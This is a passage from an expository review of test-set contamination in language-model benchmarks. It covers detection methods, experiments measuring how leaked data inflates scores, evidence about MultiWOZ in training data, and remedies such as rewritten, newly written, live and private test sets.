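- **CoDeC** puts another item from the same dataset in front of each test item. This usually makes new text easier to predict, but it can make memorised text harder. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable.

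### Asking the model to complete test items

Many commercial models return little or no information about probabilities. An auditor can still give such a model the beginning of a test item and compare its continuation with the original. If the item's wording is unusual, a long exact match is good evidence that the model has seen it. A failed match is only weak evidence that the model has not, because studies reviewed by Fu and colleagues found that models need to see a text repeatedly before they can reproduce it.

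Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a test that doesn't require the model to recite anything. They ask it to predict single tokens of a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with excerpts from three similar documents added before that text. They count how often the excerpts correct a wrong prediction and how often they spoil a right one. In one patent from the model's training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. Checking 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes 2 × 16 × 100 = 3,200 requests.

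Auditors can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. The results may differ greatly from those of a text search. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied both methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. They flagged 13.8% of the questions by searching the web for matching 8-grams and the correct answer, and an average of 72.5% by asking six models to restore a hidden answer option or a hidden word.

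Neither figure is a reliable estimate of contamination. A web page that a search engine finds may not be in a model's training data, and a capable model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the question.

### How reliable the methods are

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen item from the training data gets a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen item outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

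Fu and colleagues tested several probability-based measures on models with known training data. For text from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the AUC was close to 50%. For data from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, the results varied widely. The perplexity of the first 200 tokens gave an AUC of 99.4% on one medical dataset but 59% on another. Pretraining text may be harder to detect because pretraining uses far more data, so each text leaves a weaker trace.

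Zarzecki and colleagues tested the three dataset-level methods with 2,000 documents at a time, about the size of a typical benchmark. They used four Pythia models and four parts of the Pile, each with a training split that the models had seen and a test split that they hadn't:

| Method | Seen splits identified | Unseen splits identified | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
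| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every split, so exactly half of its verdicts were correct. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the unseen documents came from the same distribution as the seen ones. When a benchmark's training and test splits differed, it wrongly flagged the difference as contamination. Across all experiments, on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct (60%).

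None of the three methods could reliably identify which split of a benchmark a model had trained on. This is a serious limitation because developers may openly use the training split, and only the test split is supposed to stay unseen.

Lau and colleagues report much better results for 11 models. Their own method distinguished seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 95%, compared with 96% for CoDeC, 73% for a completion test and 60% for Min-K%. The unseen datasets in this comparison were different collections, published after the models' training data, so a method that only detects familiar kinds of text could do well and still fail to separate two splits of one benchmark. These figures are therefore consistent with CoDeC's poor result on the Pile splits.

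Lau and colleagues acknowledge that later texts can differ in other ways, but argue that unfamiliar subject matter alone wouldn't easily explain why relevant excerpts make predictions worse on text the model saw in training. They describe their audits of commercial models as mainly exploratory.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are even harder to check. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to predict a given text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten existing detectors became less reliable after such training, even though the inflated scores remained. Most detectors did little better than guessing when the contamination came late in training.

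Contamination can also occur during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier detection methods performed close to random guessing here too, and that a new method improved the AUC by up to 30%. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of contamination in the model's internal layers and also reports better results than earlier methods. Outsiders can't use this approach if the developer keeps the model's weights private.

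If a detector finds no contamination, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on test material, especially for a recent reasoning model. When a model's training data is secret, the developer's records would be better evidence than any of these tests.

### How much contamination raises scores

To measure how much leaked items raise a score, researchers train models that differ only in whether they saw the test material.

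In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with test material from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require a written solution. They added up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions. Scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set when there were ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

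A hundred copies of the test set is a large share of the training data for models this small. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data and about 20% of the smallest model's. A test set that leaked by accident into a commercial model's training data would normally make up a far smaller share.

The gain came from memorised solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. But models of this size solve almost none of the problems without seeing them in training, so the experiment can't show whether leaked problems would help a more capable model solve similar ones.

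Memorised solutions were also easily disrupted by randomness. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were affected most, since one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token solution has a 37% chance of containing no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 400-token one only 2%.

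Training on more fresh text reduced the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set improved predictions of the test solutions for models trained on few copies of those solutions, but made them worse for models trained on more than ten. If test results get worse after fine-tuning, the model may therefore be forgetting leaked answers.

A short fact may be easier to reuse than a long solution. In Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, the leaked material was a set of arbitrary facts, each linking a code to one of four options. A model couldn't work out the right option from the task, so without the fact it had to guess. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on half of the facts with 32 repetitions, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks:

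| Model | Type of task | Fact not seen | Fact seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | database query | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python program | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | database query | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python program | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

The gains are statistically clear but fairly small for so many repetitions. If a model answers correctly when it has learned the fact and otherwise picks one of the four options at random, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/4, where r is the share of facts it has learned. An accuracy of 35.67% gives r = 14%, so even in the best case the model had learned only about one fact in seven. Singh trained only one pair of copies for each row, so the results don't show how much the gain varies between training runs.

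Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gains, which ranged from 3.21 to 10.31 points. This differs from the MATH result, probably because the reworded tasks still contained the same code and the model only had to recall one option. Value overlap in MultiWOZ is more like this case, because a tracker can reuse a memorised name even when the dialogue is worded differently.

Tseng and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of leaked text. They pretrained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on 15 to 60 billion tokens and mixed in 82 books containing LibriSpeech sentences, usually one copy of each. The leaked sentences became only slightly more probable. In one comparison, their perplexity fell from 126.3 to 123.8. With two copies of each book, the perplexity of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell by 4.7.

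They then built speech recognisers from the largest models. The table gives the word error rates, the percentage of words that a recogniser got wrong, on LibriSpeech's two test sets:

| Test set | Sentences | Clean model | Contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear recordings | leaked | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| clear recordings | not leaked | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| harder recordings | leaked | 6.85 | 6.97 |
| harder recordings | not leaked | 6.88 | 6.89 |

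On the clear recordings, the contaminated model made fewer errors on the leaked sentences, but it improved almost as much on sentences that hadn't leaked. On the harder recordings, it did slightly worse on both. This is probably because small changes in probability rarely change which transcript ranks first, especially when the audio is enough to identify the words.

More training text did not dilute the effect on probabilities here, unlike in the MATH experiment. The two studies used different model sizes and numbers of copies, so it isn't clear how much dilution to expect in a commercial model.

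The timing of the leak may matter more than the number of copies. In the experiments by Chai and colleagues, three repetitions in fine-tuning raised scores by 24 to 69 points, while ten copies of MATH in pretraining had almost no effect. This may be because a model has less training left after fine-tuning in which to forget the leaked items, though the models and benchmarks also differed. Because the effect varies so much, a standard correction, such as subtracting a fixed number of points for each leaked item, would not work.

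### Is MultiWOZ in the training data?

MultiWOZ has been public since 2018, so the training data of language models may well include it. In *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, King and Flanigan (2024) searched the public training data of StarCoder, a code-writing model, to find out whether it included MultiWOZ turns together with their labels.

For each utterance, the researchers retrieved every document that contained it in full, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. They then looked for words from the label within 500 characters of the match. If they found at least 40% of those words, they read the document themselves.

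The search found 42 turns with dialogue-state labels, equivalent to 0.06% of the 71,522 labelled turns in MultiWOZ. Of these, 36 had correct labels and 19 matched MultiWOZ word for word. It found no complete labelled dialogues. The fragments came from sources such as programming notebooks and discussions of software bugs. In one Python file, a request for a five-star hotel in the east appeared next to "hotel area = east, stars = 5".

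King and Flanigan also added some of the labelled fragments to StarCoder's prompt to test whether they would elicit memorised text. A combined score for the system's replies fell slightly, from 35.0 to 33.1, which suggests that the fragments were of little use. Settling the question would require training a second StarCoder without them.

The search counted only labelled turns. StarCoder's training data could contain many more MultiWOZ dialogues without labels, and a model can learn the hotels' names and which details go with them from the dialogue text alone. The result also can't be extended to models trained on the wider web. No one seems to have published a similar count for the general-purpose models used in most recent tests.

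This matters for "zero-shot" results, in which researchers give a model a description of the task but no training examples. The model may still have seen MultiWOZ during pretraining. King and Flanigan list these joint goal accuracy (JGA) scores on version 2.2:

| Model and prompting method | No example | One formatting example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.05% | not listed |
| StarCoder, IC-DST prompt | 15.66% | 24.58% |
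| StarCoder, RefPyDST prompt | 13.88% | 17.17% |
| Codex, IC-DST prompt | not listed | 35.02% |
| Codex, RefPyDST prompt | not listed | 40.88% |

The low scores don't rule out that a model saw MultiWOZ test data in training. A single formatting example raised StarCoder's score by 3 to 9 points, so part of the difficulty is producing the dialogue state in the expected form, and a model that had memorized every hotel in MultiWOZ could still fail at that. The higher Codex scores are equally hard to interpret, because recalled names may have contributed to them. Researchers can't retest Codex on new values because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

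A zero-shot score on the original MultiWOZ is weak evidence that a model can handle names it has never seen, because the model may have seen the dialogues in training. Scores on rebuilt sets, such as the 20.8% that Gemini-2.5-flash reached on the spoken dialogues with American names, are better evidence, though a recent model may have seen the rebuilt dialogues too.

Booking references would allow a simple completion test. In one dialogue that King and Flanigan reprint, the system confirms a hotel booking with the reference number EB5RRD33. An auditor could give a model the conversation up to that point and ask it to continue. If such codes are random strings of eight letters and digits, the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 2.8 trillion (36⁸), so a correct code would be almost conclusive evidence that the model was trained on the dialogue. The auditor should choose codes that no paper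 has reprinted and test many of them, since a model may have been trained on a dialogue without memorising its code.

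## Rewritten, refreshed and private tests for language models

If a benchmark may be in a language model's training data, researchers can rewrite its questions, write new ones, keep the questions private, or change how the model processes them. Some of these remedies take more work than others, and each has problems. As with the rebuilt MultiWOZ sets, a lower score on a rewritten test doesn't prove memorisation.

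### New numbers in old maths problems

Changing the names and numbers in a maths problem is much like replacing slot values in MultiWOZ. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems with 1,319 test items. They turned 100 of these items into templates. Each template lists the names and numbers that can change, the range for each number, and any conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new sets of 100 problems.

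The researchers checked that each template's original numbers still gave the original answer, and they read ten samples from each template. They also reread any new problem that fewer than two models had solved.

Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new problems, although some hardly changed:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Average of the 50 new sets | Standard deviation between sets |
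|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 |

Some other figures in the paper look like copying errors. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version both have 25.6% on the new problems, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

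Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer stays correct when only the names change but not when the numbers do. The same pattern would appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

### The dispute over what the fall means

Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause, but they also conclude more broadly that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. Their critics have proposed simpler explanations: chance and the larger numbers in the rewritten questions.

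Whether chance could explain the falls in score depends on how one treats the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new sets differed from it. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard error of that average is 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, so the fall of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors. But the original score also comes from a single set of 100 problems. Compared with the spread between single sets, the fall is 2.6 standard deviations for Gemma 2 9B and only 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini.

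*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) makes a similar objection. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but accept that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. The other 12 could still have real drops of a few points, which a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss.

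The new problems also contain larger numbers. In the paper's example, the original problem has 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original problem. The ICLR Blogposts critique estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This difference of 4.5 points is not far below the model's total fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose score didn't fall, the difference is only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, but Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. After they corrected for it, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant.

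The researchers also had the models write short programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Larger numbers then no longer predicted failure, and Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the new problems, which suggests that it had struggled mostly with arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in maths, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. Memorisation therefore remains a plausible cause for a few models, but the results don't support a general conclusion about whether language models can reason.

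The largest score drops came from a separate version, GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score dropped to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model wrote the extra details, and at first scores fell about as much as in the original study. A second language model then filtered the 945 problems, keeping only the 117 whose extra details it judged truly irrelevant. On these, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated the details as relevant, and that current models handle school arithmetic reliably.

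The filtering may have made the test too easy, though, because a language model did the judging and may have removed the details that confuse language models. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the kiwi mistake, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, didn't release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders can't check how many of its problems were ambiguous.

### Rewording whole sentences

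Researchers can also reword a test item and keep its answer. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) did this for WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model chooses between two options to fill a blank. An item might be "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the _ was too big", with "trophy" and "suitcase" as the options.

Five language models rewrote each of the 1,267 sentences in the validation set so that the blank came last. People chose the best version of each and corrected 433 by hand. They also removed 82 sentences because the originals were faulty. In a sample of 100 rewritten sentences, all three annotators accepted 85.

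Every model in the main comparison did worse on the reworded sentences. To find out whether memorisation was the cause, Gevers and colleagues also reworded 100 sentences from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers aren't public, and 100 from the Winograd Schema Challenge. The latter is an older test that dates from 2012, and many of its items are in common training datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after rewording:

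| Model | WinoGrande, validation set | WinoGrande, private answers | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |

Scores fell most on the older test, as one would expect if the models had memorised it, but they also fell on sentences with private answers. Llama 2 70B lost 9 points on those sentences, which gives a rough estimate of how much rewording lowers its score without memorisation. It lost 22 points on the older test, so the remaining 13 may come from memorisation, although this estimate is very uncertain with samples of 100.

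A search of the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, found none of the validation sentences. The largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%, which also suggests another cause for the drop.

The change in scoring may be part of the explanation. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that follow, such as "was too big", which are the same for both options. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This gives a common word an advantage over a rare one, whatever the sentence means. Gevers and colleagues consider the new scoring a better measure of the task. Researchers could separate the effect of rewording from the effect of scoring by rewording the sentences but leaving the blank in the middle, so that the original scoring still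 works.

### New problems matched to old ones

Newly written problems don't depend on the old wording, but they have to be equally difficult. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems, as a counterpart to GSM8K. They worked at Scale AI, which produces training data, and used only human writers.

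Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. This produced 2,108 problems. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The answers agreed on 1,419 problems, and 1,375 of those passed a quality check. The researchers then dropped 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which avoids one of the issues with GSM-Symbolic.

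They compared the difficulty of the two sets in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| People pick the one GSM1k problem out of five | right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance |
| People solve as many problems as they can in 15 minutes | 4.07 from GSM8K, 4.36 from GSM1k |
| Two language models older than GSM8K try both sets | little difference |

The last check is probably the weakest, because models that old are likely to fail on most problems in both sets. Still, the checks together make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder.

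Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* quotes 13% from this study, perhaps from an earlier version.) Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about equally well on both sets. For a model with about 80% accuracy, a gap of up to 3 points could be due to chance, so a consistent pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's result.

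Exposure to the test only partly explains the gap. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have a larger gap, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a maths model, had one of the largest gaps even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a gap can also arise when developers train on very similar problems, or choose the version of a model that does best on GSM8K.

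Equal scores on the old and new tests don't show that a model never saw the old one. If a model can solve a share *a* of the problems without having seen them, memorising every answer can add at most 1 − *a* to its score, which is only 5 points for a model that would score 95% anyway. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap. They think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for this model alone, so the model is probably good enough to solve new problems too.

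By June 2024, the top models already scored over 95% on GSM8K. With scores this close to the maximum, we can learn little about what current models have memorised by comparing their results on GSM8K and GSM1k.

### Adding recent questions

Another approach is to keep adding questions that are newer than the models. LiveBench, which began in 2024, bases many of its questions on recent material such as maths competitions and news articles. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same approach works for questions about images, using an automated way to update MMBench, a multiple-choice test. The first update has about 5,900 questions.

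The process has four main steps:

1. A language model describes each task in the original benchmark, including typical features of its images. Questions about direction, for example, often use maps.
2. The system searches for new images, in some cases only those uploaded within the past year. If fewer than seven of the first ten results suit the task, it changes the search terms.
3. Language models write a question, an answer and a plan for working out the answer.
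4. Other programs carry out the plan, for example by detecting objects or extracting text from the image. A language model without access to the image then works out the answer from their results. The system keeps the question only if the two answers match.

An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Liu and colleagues estimate that making a dataset of this size by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars.

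People who checked samples of the questions found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 230 questions have a wrong answer. These errors matter little when the best model tested scores 83%, but they would make scores near 96% hard to interpret.

The six models ranked similarly on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This could mean that one model moved two places and two others moved one. The ranking also depended on which models helped to build the test. In the main version, where GPT-5 Mini handled the task descriptions and the image search, Qwen2.5-VL came first with 83.1% and Qwen3-VL third with 80.4%. When Qwen models took over these two steps, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL third with 80.0%. Qwen3-VL had helped to build this second version, so developers should be careful about testing a model on questions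 it helped to produce.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on each question with its confidence on a paraphrase. On average, confidence was higher on the original wording by 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for the new questions. They treat the smaller difference as a sign of weaker memorisation. But the model can't have memorised the wording of questions that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote after its release. About half of the MMBench difference may therefore have another cause, perhaps that the paraphrases are less clear.

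Recent questions don't stay unseen for long after publication. Scores from different updates also aren't directly comparable, because one update may be easier than another. To measure progress, researchers have to retest older models on each new version.

### Keeping the test private

A private test can stay unseen for longer, but outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes. Running it also requires bringing the test and the model together. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes TRUCE, a system in which either the test's owner runs the model or both sides use a secure computing environment. The first option requires developers to hand over their model, which many companies won't do. If the owner instead sends the questions to a company's model over the internet, the company receives them.

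Zhang and colleagues had to accept this risk with GSM1k. They assumed that companies don't normally train on such requests, but held back some extra problems that they never sent out. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A fixed release date lets others eventually check a private test, but it can't be used as a private test after that.

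Researchers may also avoid a private test because it is inconvenient. WinoGrande's creators kept the test answers private, so many researchers reported scores on the public validation set instead. Keeping the answers private therefore did little to protect the scores that people compare.

### Encoding the questions or correcting the model

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't easily learn from. When a language model processes a question, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer. It can use these numbers to continue the text without the original words, but standard training requires the words. Benchmark creators would therefore publish the stored numbers, one more set of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer as ordinary text.

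The stored numbers work only for the model that produced them, so other models need a translation, which may introduce errors. With Llama 2 7B, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 GB, though strong compression could reduce this to 350 MB. Attackers can recover the text from the stored numbers of some models, although this is harder with many newer designs. They may also be able to simply ask the model to repeat the question, which it can probably do if it can answer the question from these numbers.

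The paper lists MultiWOZ among the benchmarks poorly suited to this method, because each turn of a conversation depends on earlier ones. It presents the method as a direction for research, and the method can't yet routinely replace ordinary tests.

Chai and colleagues leave the test unchanged and try to correct the contaminated model while it answers. In their method, DeconIEP, a separate small network chooses small changes to the numbers that represent the words of a question. They train this network on 400 benchmark questions to bring the contaminated model's answers closer to those of a reference model, usually an earlier version with less exposure to the test.

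These are the accuracies on leaked questions that the contaminated models had seen three times in training:

| Model and test | Clean model | Contaminated model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
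| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |

The correction removed most of the inflation in four of the six cases, but left between 0.7 and 24.6 points of inflation. It also lowered accuracy on an unrelated benchmark by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Allowing larger changes reduced the remaining inflation for Llama 3 on MMLU from 16.5 to 3.4 points, but increased the accuracy loss on the unrelated benchmark from 4.1 to 7.0 points.

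In real use, evaluators have no clean model to compare with, so they can't tell how much inflation is left. The method might also remove real progress, because it trains the newer model to answer more like the older one. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models don't normally give.

### What to report with a score

Whatever remedy they choose, researchers should report the overlap they found, as the ICLR Blogposts critique also recommends. Readers need to know which data the researchers searched, how they searched it, how many items overlapped, and the score with and without those items. The search by Gevers and colleagues provides most of this for Llama 1 65B on WinoGrande:

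| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Data searched | RedPajama v1, an open reconstruction of Llama 1's training data |
| Method | search for complete test sentences |
| Overlap found | 22 of 1,267 sentences (1.7%) |
| Score on all items | 77% |
| Score without the overlapping items | between 76.6% and 78.4% |

The last row is a calculation from the other figures, because the exact score depends on how many of the 22 sentences the model got right. If a share *s* of the items overlaps and the total score is *A*, removing those items lowers the score by at most

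s × (1 − A) / (1 − s).

Here the limit is 0.4 points. For a model that scores 70% on a test with 16% overlap, it would be 5.7 points. The limit covers only the overlap the search found, so the report should also state what the search could have missed, such as paraphrases or data from later training stages.

For a rewritten test, a report should give the scores on both versions, the number of original items and any change in scoring. It should also compare the difficulty of the two versions, for example by comparing the size of the numbers in maths problems. If a developer hasn't disclosed the training data, the report should state that the overlap is unknown and give the dates the questions were written and first published, so that readers can compare them with the model's date.
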